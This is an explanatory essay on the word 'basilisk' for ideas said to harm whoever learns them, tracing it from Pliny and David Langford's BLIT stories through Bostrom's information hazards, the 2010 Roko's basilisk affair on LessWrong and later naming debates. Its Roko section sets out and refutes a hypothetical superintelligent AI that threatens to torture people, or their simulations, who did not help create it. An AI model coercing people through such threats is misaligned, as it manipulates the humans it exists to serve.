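# "Basilisk" as a word for ideas said to harm whoever learns them

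## Where does the word "basilisk" for a harmful idea come from?

A basilisk is an idea, image or piece of information that supposedly harms a person who perceives or understands it. In a typical use of the word, the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Basilisks* uses "text basilisk" for a story that kills its readers, like the one in an 1889 tale by Ambrose Bierce. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, an argument that a user called Roko posted in 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence. Roko argued that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help create it. The argument's name came from science fiction. In 1988 the British writer David Langford published a story about computer-generated pictures that kill whoever sees them, and over the following decade he and other writers called such pictures basilisks, after the mythical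 reptile. Since 2010 people have also applied the word to other frightening arguments and to jokes.

### The reptile and the picture

Pliny the Elder, writing his *Natural History* in about 79 AD, describes the basilisk as a small snake from Cyrene, in what is now Libya. It has a white mark on its head like a diadem, which suits its Greek name, "little king", and its breath scorches grass and breaks stones. Pliny says that, like another beast called the catoblepas, it kills anyone who sees its eyes. Many later writers said instead that the basilisk killed people by looking at them. The modern sense matches Pliny's version, since an idea can harm only the person who takes it in.

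Langford's story "Blit" (often printed "BLIT") appeared in the September/October 1988 issue of the British magazine *Interzone*, according to his online list of his writings. The title stands for Berryman Logical Imaging Technique, named after the fictional researcher Vernon Berryman, who developed it. The technique produces pictures, called BLIT images, that stop the brain of anyone who sees them. The main character, a terrorist named Robbo, uses a stencil and an aerosol can to spray an image nicknamed the Parrot on walls in a largely Asian neighbourhood. He wears goggles that break up his own view of it. The police catch him at the door of a gay pub, and four officers die when they look at the stencil. Their colleagues can hardly charge him, because no law covers "brain hacking" and anyone who looked at the stencil to confirm what it shows would die.

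Robbo still dies. While waiting in his cell, he cannot stop recalling the distorted pieces of the Parrot he glimpsed through his goggles, and his brain assembles them into the true pattern. Thinking of the pattern kills him, even with no picture in front of him. This ending brings "BLIT" closer to the later sense of "basilisk" than its usual summary, a story about killer images, suggests.

The fictional science came from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Langford told Andrew Liptak in *Author Spotlight*, a 2012 interview for the magazine *Lightspeed*, that the notion had been in his mind ever since he read the book. Its subject is Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem, which applies to any consistent formal system that has mechanically checkable rules and is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to use such a system's own vocabulary to build a true sentence that the system cannot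 prove. In effect, the sentence means "this system cannot prove me". Hofstadter's favourite analogy is a record whose vibrations shake a particular record player to pieces. If the player is faithful enough to reproduce every sound, it will also reproduce the one that destroys it. Langford replaced the player with human eyesight and the record with a picture, and wondered about images "that the human optical software can't process".

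In *Different Kinds of Darkness*, a sequel from 2000 that *Lightspeed* later reprinted, a maths teacher explains the reasoning to a class. The teacher says Gödel and Alan Turing proved that for any computer, certain problems will "crash it and stop it dead". Berryman then asked whether some problem could crash a human brain, and he found one. Finally, he turned the problem into a picture, which made it "a problem you can't ignore". The plot depends on this last step, because a reader can put down an ordinary paradox, but people's eyes process a pattern before they can choose not to see it.

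This does not hold up as mathematics. A formal system keeps working even if one of its sentences can't be proved. Turing showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish, but a program that runs forever doesn't damage the machine. The idea of a crash comes from Hofstadter's analogy, and Langford knowingly borrowed it for fiction. In *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, on his website Ansible, he recalls that Gödel's "logical Trojan Horse" and some reading about the failings of pattern-recognition software came together "in a blaze of implausibility".

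The sequel also describes a defence against the pictures. Schoolchildren find a weaker BLIT image, the Trembler, in a photocopier and dare one another to stare at it, building up from a few seconds to twenty. When someone pins the Parrot to the school door, a boy who has practised sees it and only loses consciousness. His teacher calls this accidental training "a sort of vaccination". The adults had relied on concealment, using chips in the children's optic nerves to black out every street and window where an image might appear.

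### The name becomes a common noun

In "BLIT", the word basilisk appears only in a secrecy marking, "SECRET * BASILISK", on extracts from an official document. The *comp.basilisk FAQ* uses it as an everyday noun. This piece parodies the lists of frequently asked questions that Usenet newsgroups, the discussion boards of the early internet, kept for newcomers. Langford lists its first publication as 2 December 1999, in "Futures", the short-fiction column of the scientific journal *Nature*. The copy on his website, Ansible, is a later revision, marked "Revised 27 June 2006".

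The newsgroup in the title belongs to a fictional world where the deadly images have spread. Posting an image file carries a mandatory death penalty in many countries, the web has gone back to plain text, and users refer to basilisks by serial number, with the Parrot as B-1. Question six is "Why 'basilisk'?" The answer is that a basilisk is a mythical reptile "whose mere gaze can turn people to stone". (In myth, that power belongs to Medusa.) The answer adds that people could safely view the mythical creature in a mirror. This is generally not true of the modern kind, although a few asymmetric ones, such as B-756, are deadly only in reflected form or only in unreflected form.

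According to another answer in the FAQ, Berryman imagined the mind as a formal, deterministic computing system, which certain thoughts can crash because the mind is "physically or logically incapable of thinking" them. The image only delivers the lethal thought, so the concept doesn't require a picture, and a sufficiently harmful argument could also count as a basilisk.

### Forerunners and borrowers

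Earlier writers used the idea without calling it a basilisk. In Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud* (1957), a well-meaning, intelligent gas cloud offers its knowledge to scientists on Earth, but there is so much of it that those who try to absorb it die of mental overload. Piers Anthony's *Macroscope* (October 1969) is closer to Langford's "BLIT". In it, a signal called the Destroyer jams communication between the stars. The signal begins as a visual lesson in symbolic logic and builds up to concepts that destroy only minds intelligent enough to follow them. The first episode of *Monty Python's Flying Circus*, broadcast the same month, included a sketch about a joke so funny that soldiers who hear it laugh themselves to death. Langford told Liptak that the Python parallel occurred to him only after "BLIT", so the sketch was not a source for the story.

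A less famous story, Christopher Cherniak's "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution" (1978), used Langford's mathematical premise ten years before he did, with words in place of a picture. It concerns a riddle that puts people into a coma. Nobody can isolate the riddle from the data around it, because anyone who identifies it succumbs. The story tentatively describes the riddle as "the Gödel sentence for the human Turing machine". Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted the story in their 1981 anthology *The Mind's I*.

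Much of this account of the idea's ancestry comes from Langford himself. He names Hoyle, Anthony and Monty Python in the essay on his website, in the FAQ, and in the SF Encyclopedia's entry on basilisks, which he wrote at the urging of the critic John Clute and signed with his initials, DRL. The entry's verdict that the BLIT stories "proved mildly influential in sf circles" is therefore his estimate of his own work, and probably a modest one.

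Books by other writers are better evidence. In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), a character who suspects that spies are watching her screen types a warning that she is about to display "the Langford Mind-Erasing Fractal Basilisk". Egan calls the image itself a basilisk, five years before the FAQ appeared in *Nature*. He also uses the idea in a new way, since the warning can work without a lethal image if the spy has heard of one and doesn't want to risk seeing it.

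The narrator of Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) does not believe in its "Langford visual hack". She regards the hack as a viral meme, "replicating down the centuries like an old joke", and complains that it wastes resources whenever people act on the slim chance that anything a person can think of, somebody can do. Her complaint distinguishes the harm the image would do if it worked from the waste of guarding against it, which happens whether it works or not. The word "basilisk" tends to be used for both without distinction, but on the narrator's account only the waste has ever been real. Langford quotes the passage in his essay and adds that he hopes she is right.

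By the end of the 2000s, the term had spread beyond Langford's own work. The 1995 computer game *Frontier: First Encounters* included news items about a "Langford Basilisk" that home computers had become powerful enough to generate. Charles Stross wrote of "Langford fractals" in *Accelerando* (2005). The term appears without Langford's name in *Eclipse Phase* (2009), a role-playing game about technologically altered humans, where "basilisk hacks" attack the mind of anyone who perceives them.

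The stories had also reached the kind of people who later gathered on LessWrong. Tony Finch (2001), in *Most 200{0,1} prescient SciFi author?*, an email about who first thought of a mind-crashing image, went through the Langford stories one by one and quoted Egan's line. Finch had at first remembered the idea but not the story's title or author. Eugene Leitl forwarded the email to the Extropians list, a forum for transhumanists, people who hope to overcome human limits through technology. The email doesn't show how many subscribers already knew the term, but it put the word, the stories and Egan's joke in front of them nine years before Roko posted. Langford's creation has since become harder to find than Roko's. A commenter on MetaFilter's *Bitrot that doesn't kill posts makes them stronger* (2022) had forgotten what the Parrot was called and complained that it was now hard to find on Google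 among the results for "Roko's Basilisk".

### Information hazards and snowclones

Discussions of basilisks use a more sober term from philosophy, "information hazard". Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". The definition appeared in a draft of the paper, Bostrom (2009), before Roko's post.

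An information hazard and a basilisk differ in who gets hurt and in whether the information has to be true. A basilisk harms the person who learns it. One of Bostrom's examples of an information hazard is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which endangers people who will never read it but leaves the biologist who reads it unharmed. Bostrom also lists some risks to the person who holds the knowledge, but they are a small part of his catalogue. His paper excludes false information, whereas people may call an idea a basilisk if it frightens or obsesses someone, even if it is false.

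In practice, the terms "basilisk" and "information hazard" overlap, partly because of an abbreviation. LessWrong's topic page *Information Hazards* shortens "information hazard" to "infohazard" and gives two examples. The first is a formula for easy cold fusion in a garage, which would endanger the whole neighbourhood. The second is an idea that causes people "great mental harm", which is nearly the definition of a basilisk.

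The other term, "snowclone", comes from linguistics and means a stock phrase with an open slot that speakers fill with new words, such as "X is the new Y". The Christian Science Monitor's *Word people love to play with 'snowclones'* recounts that in 2003 the linguist Geoffrey Pullum was looking for a name for this kind of customizable cliché. He had in mind journalists' habit of opening with the number of words that Eskimos supposedly have for snow, then claiming that some other people must have as many for something else. *The Economist* had done this with Germans and bureaucracy. Pullum asked readers of Language Log, a group blog about language, for a name, and the economist Glen Whitman proposed "snowclone", a pun on the snow cone. The newsletter Words and things dates that discussion to 2004. In "X's basilisk", the open slot is the owner's name.

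## How did Roko's post turn a science-fiction term into a general word?

On 23 July 2010 Roko published a LessWrong post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". One commenter compared its central idea to Langford's deadly images. Within hours the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post and banned discussion of it. The ban spread the word "basilisk" far more than the argument had.

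### The argument

Roko was a prolific contributor to LessWrong and an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky had co-founded it, and by 2010 its aim was to make sure that superhuman AI, when it came, would be safe. He had suggested that such an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV: roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Roko considered how an AI like this might treat the people who could have helped to create it. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

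1. A benevolent, superintelligent AI would want to have existed sooner. RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, gives the reason in its article *Roko's basilisk*: some 150,000 people die every day, and the AI could have saved them.
2. The AI can't change the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do. Suppose it has committed itself to punishing everyone who knew that humanity might go extinct and gave too little to prevent it. (Roko set the standard at 100% of disposable income.) People who foresee the punishment may then give more.
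3. The threat can influence only people who have thought of it. Punishing anyone else would not have raised another penny.
4. Learning the argument therefore appears to expose a person to punishment. Roko added that if donors gave more out of fear, the AI would be "even more likely to want to punish" them.

The fourth step makes the argument a basilisk. In Roko's scenario, people who ignored the subject could expect "a world of fun and plenty", while perhaps half of the donors, the less generous ones, went through a living hell.

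Many of those donors would be dead before the AI existed, but in the argument the AI could punish a simulation of the dead person instead. Yudkowsky held that a faithful copy of you is you, and many of the people upset by the argument seem to have agreed. Anyone who doesn't regard the copy's pain as their own has little reason to fear this punishment.

Roko offered all this as a reason not to build such an AI. In the comments, he proposed replacing CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives" against people trying to prevent extinction. When another commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to SIAI's gates, Roko replied that he sided with the mob.

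The title refers to a way out for donors in the meantime. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky considered obviously true, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. A donor could therefore buy a lottery ticket and resolve to give any winnings to AI research. In some branch the ticket would win, and the donor would have met the AI's demand for the price of a ticket. When someone asked Roko whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

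### Why the threat fails

The obvious objection is that the punishment comes too late. Once the AI exists, people have already given or not given, so torturing them would only waste resources. LessWrong commenters generally rejected the argument on these grounds, according to the wiki that LessWrong shares with the Alignment Forum. The objection is sound in causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, under which an agent should choose the action with the best effects.

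Yudkowsky had proposed timeless decision theory as a rival to causal decision theory, partly because of cases like the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. An agent that follows causal decision theory will defect even against an exact copy of itself, since defecting pays more whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets $1. An agent that follows timeless decision theory recognizes that the copy's choice will match its own, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and it cooperates.

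Agents like this can keep a bargain that nobody enforces, even if they live at different times. Roko saw that an agent able to keep such a bargain might also carry out a threat. If a person today could work out exactly how the future AI would reason, its readiness to punish could influence that person before the AI existed. This is acausal blackmail, a threat between parties who never communicate.

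In his first comment on the post, Yudkowsky recommended accepting bargains of this kind and ignoring the blackmail. An AI that correctly predicts that a person will ignore its threats gains nothing by making them. He also pointed out in 2010 that it was just as reasonable to imagine a second AI with the opposite demands. In a 2014 Reddit thread, he added that the AI would rather have people believe in the punishment than use resources to inflict it. Its victims could rule out a bluff only if they knew in great detail how it reasons, and he thought that "literally nobody on Earth" knew enough.

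Ignoring blackmail is harder than it sounds. According to the Alignment Forum page, nobody has yet formally defined an equilibrium free of it. The lack of knowledge is the stronger objection, because someone who can't tell a real threat from a bluff gives the AI no reason to make the threat real, whichever decision theory turns out to be right.

### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky's first comment was furious. "Listen to me very closely, you idiot", he wrote, before explaining in capital letters that people should not think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give the superintelligences a motive. He said he was banning the post for that reason and to spare readers nightmares.

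The post and its comments were gone within four hours. Yudkowsky left a notice in their place, writing that the original had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He wrote that this would be reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case".

Roko deleted the rest of his contributions and left the site. He came back briefly in December 2010 and said he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas". The same month, another user tried to end the censorship by threatening to email right-wing bloggers every time a moderator deleted a post. The user hoped the emails would prompt harmful regulation and so make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. Yudkowsky followed his own advice about blackmail and did not give in. Moderators kept removing discussion of the topic until LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015.

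By then Yudkowsky had given his own account of the affair, again on Reddit in 2014. He called his outburst foolish and wrote that he had never believed Roko's scenario, but was shocked that Roko apparently did and had posted it anyway. He worried that some variant might work, and since nobody could benefit from reading any of them, "its probability of being true was irrelevant". He compared the affair to Langford's "BLIT", which he remembered loosely as a story about trolls who spray a mind-erasing picture on walls "for the lulz", and concluded that "Painting Basilisks on walls is a crap thing to do".

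Yudkowsky's comment from 2010 only partly supports this explanation. He wrote that he doubted anyone, perhaps including himself, knew enough to be in danger. But he also spoke of "a genuinely dangerous thought", and he did not distinguish Roko's version from a better one that might follow. He has acknowledged that he failed to make this clear, and readers could reasonably conclude that he believed the argument. Better support comes from February 2011, when he told another LessWrong user that the basilisk Roko had proposed "is not and never was the problem in Roko's post". He therefore held this view, at least in outline, within seven months of the deletion and more than three years before he explained it on Reddit.

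### From "the Forbidden Post" to "Roko's basilisk"

A user called jimrandomh made the comparison with Langford in the original comments. The name didn't catch on immediately. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the main source for this part of the history, records that people usually called Roko's post "the Forbidden Post" for some months.

By about the end of 2010, LessWrong users arguing over the ban had begun to write about "the basilisk" and the harm that "basilisks" in general might do. One supporter of the ban wrote, "I don't want to read a potential basilisk", and tried to judge the danger by how rational the people on each side seemed. So people on the site used "basilisk" as a common noun before they used the name "Roko's basilisk".

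The name "Roko's basilisk" first appeared on 13 February 2011, in the comments on *BOOK DRAFT*, the opening of a book that Luke Muehlhauser planned to write about ethics and superintelligent AI. Muehlhauser had promised some objections to CEV, and Yudkowsky asked him for one concrete way in which it could fail. A user called cousin_it, puzzled that Yudkowsky needed to ask, replied, "Roko's basilisk is a failure mode of CEV." He didn't explain the phrase, and the people who replied didn't need him to. Yudkowsky used the word himself in his answer, which included his remark about what was "never" the problem. Someone else objected that Roko "did not originally propose a basilisk at all", only a new solution to an obscure problem in game theory. The objection is fair to Roko's intentions, since he was writing about donors' dilemmas and the flaws of CEV, but the name describes what other people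 thought his post might do to its readers.

Google searches for "Roko's basilisk" rose sharply in late 2012. Around that time Yudkowsky joined a discussion on Reddit, where his ban did not apply, and tried to rename the idea "the Babyfucker". Nobody adopted the new name, and by 2014 he too was writing "Roko's Basilisk".

The meaning shifted as the phrase spread. For cousin_it, the basilisk was a scenario. In David Auerbach's July 2014 article about the affair for the online magazine *Slate*, it is often the AI itself, which might "see that this sort of blackmail gets you to help it". A few lines away he writes about the danger of "the idea of the Basilisk". People still use the name for both the scenario and the AI. Using it for the AI is closer to the myth, in which the basilisk is a monster, but it can mislead because in the generic sense the basilisk is the idea.

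### Who was harmed?

Roko's post contains the first report of harm. In it, he mentions someone at SIAI who had worried about such a punishment "to the point of having terrible nightmares", so at least one person was frightened before the post existed. Yudkowsky's notice about psychological damage contains no numbers and doesn't describe the damage. Roko's regret is first-hand, but it extends well beyond this argument, since he also wished he had never followed the link that introduced him to transhumanism.

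After RationalWiki's article on LessWrong briefly mentioned the affair, distressed readers began emailing the editors for help. The editors responded with a separate article, which includes a section of reassurance and advice. They don't say how many readers emailed, but they explain that people turned to them because LessWrong refused to discuss the idea and had deleted comments containing many good refutations. The ban therefore probably made things worse for some of the people it was supposed to protect.

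The only figures on anxiety about the basilisk come from the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, an online questionnaire for users of the site and the blogs and forums that had grown out of it. One question was whether respondents had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. Of those who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes "but only because I worry about everything", and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. Respondents chose whether to take part, so these percentages may not hold for LessWrong's readers as a whole. A yes could also mean only brief unease.

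Another question, about the longest time anyone had spent worrying, is more informative.

| Longest time spent worrying | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 714 |
| A few seconds to an hour | 711 |
| A day to a week | 80 |
| A month or more | 13 |

Here 804 people reported some period of worry, even though only 331 had reported any anxiety. Presumably many of them didn't count a few seconds' worry as anxiety. Four of the 13 people in the last row answered "years". Some of them may have been joking, and the survey would have missed anyone who had left the community in distress. Still, both the figures and the letters to RationalWiki indicate that lasting distress occurred but was rare.

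### Did LessWrong believe it?

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous RationalWiki editor described the censored idea and assured readers that "they really do believe that". The editor inferred this from Yudkowsky's behaviour. Auerbach was more careful in *Slate*, writing that "at least some of the LessWrong members" accepted the necessary assumptions. But his title was "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and he passed on a friend's suggestion that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism".

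Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor, published a correction on the site on 5 October 2015, as the ban ended. He pointed out that other users had promptly rejected Roko's reasoning and that critics had its purpose backwards. RationalWiki had presented it as an argument for donating to AI projects, but Bensinger knew of no one who had used it that way. Roko claimed that a certain kind of AI, if built, would punish donors who held back. Someone who accepted this could either donate or try to stop the AI from being built, and Roko wanted to stop it.

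Bensinger is right about the purpose, as Roko's own comments show. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether people believed the argument. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* acknowledges that the original comments contained extensive refutations, and that neither Yudkowsky nor LessWrong endorsed the argument. It also reports that some commenters complained that reading the post had put them in greater danger. Its main criticism is that the community accepted nearly all of the argument's premises.

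The survey partly supports both sides. Asked whether Roko's argument was correct, 1,055 people (71.8%) said no and 75 (5.1%) said yes, though eight of those 75 had said they didn't know what the argument was. Another 339 (23.1%) thought the argument was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, which is close to what RationalWiki alleged. The answers date from six years after the post, so they can't show what its first readers thought.

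The survey also offers evidence on two of the ruder suggestions. Autistic people were somewhat more likely to be anxious about the basilisk, but the increase was much larger for people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder. People who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely to have donated to MIRI, but their most common donation was ten dollars, a surprisingly small sum for anyone trying to avoid eternal torture. People who worry about AI in general are probably more likely both to donate and to find the basilisk frightening.

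### How the ban spread the word

Far-fetched posts full of local jargon were common on LessWrong, and users normally voted them down and forgot them. Roko's might have been forgotten too, but the ban made it interesting to outsiders and stopped the people who understood it from explaining what was wrong with it. So for several years, the main source on the subject was RationalWiki, whose editors had struggled to follow the original post.

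In November 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned Roko's basilisk, and LessWrong users prepared for curious visitors in a thread called *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. One of them noted that RationalWiki's page was "pretty solidly on top of google search" and suggested publishing a page on what LessWrong actually thought. The site did so almost a year later. Even in the 2016 survey of LessWrong's own readers and their circle, nearly as many people said they had read a critic's summary of the argument on RationalWiki (314) as said they had read it in Roko's post (323).

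The attempt to suppress the post drew attention to it, a clear example of the Streisand effect. Bostrom writes in his paper on information hazards that often "the best response is no response", advice that would have helped here. The Alignment Forum page compares the affair to the way people share links to shocking websites, partly out of curiosity and partly as a prank. Warning labels themselves attract people, and Auerbach could truthfully tell *Slate*'s readers that the basilisk was "quite literally forbidden knowledge" on LessWrong.

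The ban also made Langford's word fit better, because the moderators were hiding an argument as the authorities in his fiction hide the deadly images. People who had never heard of "BLIT" learned the word from the story of the ban, and with it a broader meaning. The Alignment Forum page defines a basilisk as "any information that harms or endangers the people who hear it", with no mention of pictures. The standard of proof changed too. In Langford's stories, dead bodies show that an image is a basilisk, but Roko's argument got the name because one commenter noticed a resemblance, and it kept the name after most people who examined it had decided that the threat was empty.

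## Which ideas deserve the name?

In 2011 a LessWrong user asked whether anyone had "a really solid working definition" of a basilisk. The question came up in the comments on a post about scientific self-help, the first in Luke Muehlhauser's series *The Science of Winning at Life*. The people who answered disagreed about what sort of harm should count.

### Basilisks and ugly truths

The conversation had moved from self-help to pick-up advice, which teaches men how to attract women. One user warned that this material "does contain basilisks". When a reader asked to see them, the user hesitated to post them publicly for fear that moderators would delete the account. Another user, wedrifid, who found Roko's basilisk "just cute", offered to read them privately.

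Wedrifid received a set of sensible warnings about mistakes a learner might make, and decided that "basilisk" was the wrong word for them. A basilisk kills people who look at it, but these were "things that you are better off looking at". The only reader they might harm was a pessimist looking for an excuse not to try. Wedrifid encouraged the author to publish them.

The request for a definition got two answers. On the broader one, a basilisk is knowledge that makes a person significantly worse off through understanding it. Wedrifid objected that this also covers "ugly truths", which hurt only because the world is worse than people would like. By that definition, the diagnosis of a serious illness would count as a basilisk, and so would most bad news.

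On the narrower definition, comprehending a basilisk may do "substantial damage to one's instrumental rationality", the ability to choose actions that serve one's own goals. This definition is better at excluding the diagnosis, because a patient who hears it may be miserable but can still look for treatment, whereas someone who sees a BLIT image can't do anything.

The line between ugly truths and basilisks in the narrower sense isn't always clear. The SF Encyclopedia discusses the Total Perspective Vortex, from Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), alongside Langford's images. The Vortex makes its victims realize how insignificant they are in the universe, and the realization normally kills them. This is clearly an ugly truth, but it also meets the narrower definition. That definition depends on how badly a truth disables the person who learns it, and despair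 can be bad enough to stop a person from acting.

Wedrifid's own example of a possible basilisk combined two religious ideas. The first is Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and the reward may be infinite. The second, taught by some Christians, is that children who die before they are old enough to answer for their beliefs go to heaven. A person who took both seriously might conclude that killing a child who was likely to grow up an unbeliever would benefit the child. Another user objected that nobody would act on this without being certain that heaven exists. The reply was that certainty isn't needed, because if the stakes are unlimited, even "a 0.05% hunch" outweighs every earthly loss.

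The arithmetic is right, but the example fits the word poorly because the main victims would be the children. It is closer to what Bostrom calls an ideological hazard, an idea that does damage by combining with a person's other beliefs. He imagines a man named Bob who obeys a certain scripture but hasn't yet come across its command to drink sea water. Learning of the command would harm Bob, but not a reader who didn't share his faith.

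### The drowning child

LessWrong users later disagreed about what to do with a basilisk once someone has found it. Around the start of 2018, Zvi Mowshowitz published a review of *The Elephant in the Brain*, in which Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue that hidden motives, such as showing off, drive much of human behaviour. Mowshowitz disliked the suggestion that people who give to charity inefficiently don't really care about others. He traced this attitude partly to the philosopher Peter Singer and wrote, "At this point I consider the drowning child argument a Basilisk".

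Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because people ought to prevent bad things when they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He also argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people with money to spare ought to give it to save strangers from dying of hunger and disease.

Mowshowitz thought the argument dangerous because it treats ordinary partiality as a fault. People care more about those who are near them or similar to them, and he doubted that a civilization could survive if they stopped. Still, he wanted everyone to "overcome and defeat" the argument as part of growing up, rather than have it suppressed.

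This puzzled a commenter, who had only heard "basilisk" used for a hazard "that should not even be mentioned". Mowshowitz agreed that his usage was unusual and possibly original. He defended it by arguing that people reinvent such ideas even if nobody mentions them, so silence leaves everyone else unprepared. He also saw some value in the struggle itself.

Another commenter thought that the right response depends on the idea. If it is so common that people will probably meet it or think of it, they need "inoculation", which means learning it together with the answers to it. If it is obscure or nobody knows an answer, it needs containment, with people warning others that such ideas may exist but keeping quiet about any they find. The commenter put the drowning child in the inoculation group because, although it can cause great distress, philosophy students are likely to come across it and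 there are many ways to defuse it. But the commenter leaned against calling it a basilisk, because that would weaken the word for ideas that require silence.

Users had argued over much the same thing in 2011. Wedrifid wanted to examine supposed basilisks to build up resistance to them. Another user thought it better to develop defences first, and a third asked how anyone could do that without knowing what the basilisks were. The third user favoured a collection, though not necessarily a public one, and compared it to an ammunition dump, which is usually kept locked.

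Containment is hopeless for the drowning child argument, at least. It has been in print for more than fifty years, and in 2025 David Edmonds published a book about it. Neri describes the book as "the biography of an idea" in *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*. Containment also risks suppressing useful ideas. The person who wrote the pick-up warnings thought they were too dangerous to post, and it took a second reader to see that they were useful.

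Inoculation assumes that people ought to reject the idea. But if Singer is right, someone who has "overcome" his argument has only learned to ignore a duty. Accepting the argument brings guilt and expense, but it may also save a stranger's life, and a definition that counts only harm to the knower omits that benefit.

### Basilisk, infohazard and cognitohazard

Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards includes many ways in which true information can harm the person who has it, along with other kinds of risk. Some are trivial, such as the "spoiler hazard" Bostrom's father faced when Bostrom's grandfather hinted at the results of recorded football matches. A recovering alcoholic who reads a vivid description of a fine wine faces a "temptation hazard". A dying mother faces a "disappointment hazard" if a letter telling her that her son has been killed in a war may reach her before she dies.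 Bostrom includes disappointment hazards, which wedrifid called "ugly truths" and wanted to leave out.

Three of his other categories are more relevant to basilisks:

- **Knowing too much.** When Stalin's second wife died in 1932, apparently by suicide, officials attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false certificate, and the state later executed them after a supposedly unrelated trial. Knowledge put them in danger, but only because other people knew they had it. Someone whom the authorities wrongly suspected of knowing the truth might have been in just as much danger.
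- **Commitment hazards.** Sometimes knowing a fact makes it harder for a person to stick to a course of action. Bostrom's example is blackmail, which can't work until the victim hears about the threat. Roko's argument has the same structure. It would count as an information hazard in Bostrom's sense only if the threat were real, since his definition excludes falsehoods.
- **Neuropsychological hazards.** Some information may have bad effects because of the way human brains happen to be built, even though a better-designed mind would handle it safely. Langford's images are an extreme fictional case.

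Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with risks to humanity's future, pointed out that hazards that directly harm the knower had no established name as a group. It also complained that some people used "information hazard" only for these, although the information hazards most worth worrying about usually threaten other people.

In 2020 a LessWrong user called eukaryote tried to clear up the confusion by proposing a separate word for ideas that harm the person who knows them. Eukaryote first chose "memetic hazard", but a commenter from Convergence Analysis thought it sounded more like a name for any harmful idea that spreads and changes as people pass it on. Eukaryote then switched to "cognitohazard", a word from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project about an organization that locks up dangerous and impossible things.

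Eukaryote's examples range from a BLIT image to a catchy tune. Another is the knowledge that Amazon will deliver a five-pound bag of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet, on demand. This knowledge is dangerous only to people who like the sweets, so eukaryote would call it a "potential cognitohazard" if somebody shouted it into a crowd.

Some commenters doubted that a new word would help. One preferred Bostrom's existing labels, under which the Swedish Fish are a temptation or a distraction. Another, who had worked on information hazards, said that people already used "memetic hazard" for information that harms the knower, and that giving it a second meaning would cause the same kind of confusion as the names Council of Europe, Council of the European Union and European Council. The same commenter thought "cognition hazard" suggested something narrower, such as harm from brooding, and had largely adopted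 the researcher Anders Sandberg's term "direct information hazard", which is more exact but, the commenter admitted, not very catchy.

The disagreement about names doesn't affect the underlying distinction. An infohazard can harm anyone, a cognitohazard harms the knower, however slightly, and a basilisk supposedly does severe harm through exposure alone. In fiction, "basilisk" and "cognitohazard" can be close to synonyms. For example, Matt Wixey's thriller *Basilisk*, which Aron (2025) reviewed for *New Scientist* in *Mind games*, is about cognitohazards.

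### Five cases

The Game is a joke structured like a basilisk. Anyone who thinks about it loses and is supposed to announce the loss, which makes every other player within earshot lose too.

| Case | Who is harmed? | How? | Is it safe to describe? | Must the victim believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIT image (fictional) | Anyone who sees it | Perception | Yes, in words | No |
| Roko's argument | In theory, people who understand it; in practice, a few anxious readers | In theory, a threat; in practice, fear | For most people | To feel the fear, they must think the threat could be real |
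| The drowning child | People who find it troubling | Distress and a costly duty | Not without giving the argument | At least partly |
| The Game | Anyone who plays | A rule | Not to a player | No, but they must accept the rule |
| A pathogen's genome | Anyone the pathogen could infect | Someone uses the data to make it | Yes, without the sequence | No |

A harmful thing can be described safely if the description mentions it without reproducing it. Reading "BLIT" would be safe even if the Parrot were real, because the story doesn't contain the picture. The Alignment Forum relies on the same distinction when it reserves its "Information Hazards" tag for discussion of the phenomenon, "Not for actual Information Hazards themselves". The distinction largely disappears for arguments, because a summary of the drowning child clear enough to be useful is also clear enough to persuade. Style can still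 matter, since a vivid account may stir up feelings that a dry one would not, a risk Bostrom calls an "evocation hazard".

Roko's argument is an awkward case because the harm it predicts differs from the harm it has caused. If the threat were real, an accurate summary would endanger its readers. The threat is almost certainly empty, so the remaining danger is fear, which a good refutation can reduce. An accurate summary can therefore frighten one reader and reassure another who has met only a garbled version.

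The pathogen's genome is an infohazard but not a basilisk. People can avoid a basilisk's harm by never learning the idea, but a virus that somebody else builds from the genome can infect people who have never seen it.

The Game fits the pattern better than any of the other real cases. A player can't hear about it without losing, and disbelief is no defence because there is no claim to disbelieve. Refusing to play does work, though, even if the rules don't allow it. Losing also causes only a moment's annoyance, so the Game lacks the serious harm that makes the idea of a basilisk frightening.

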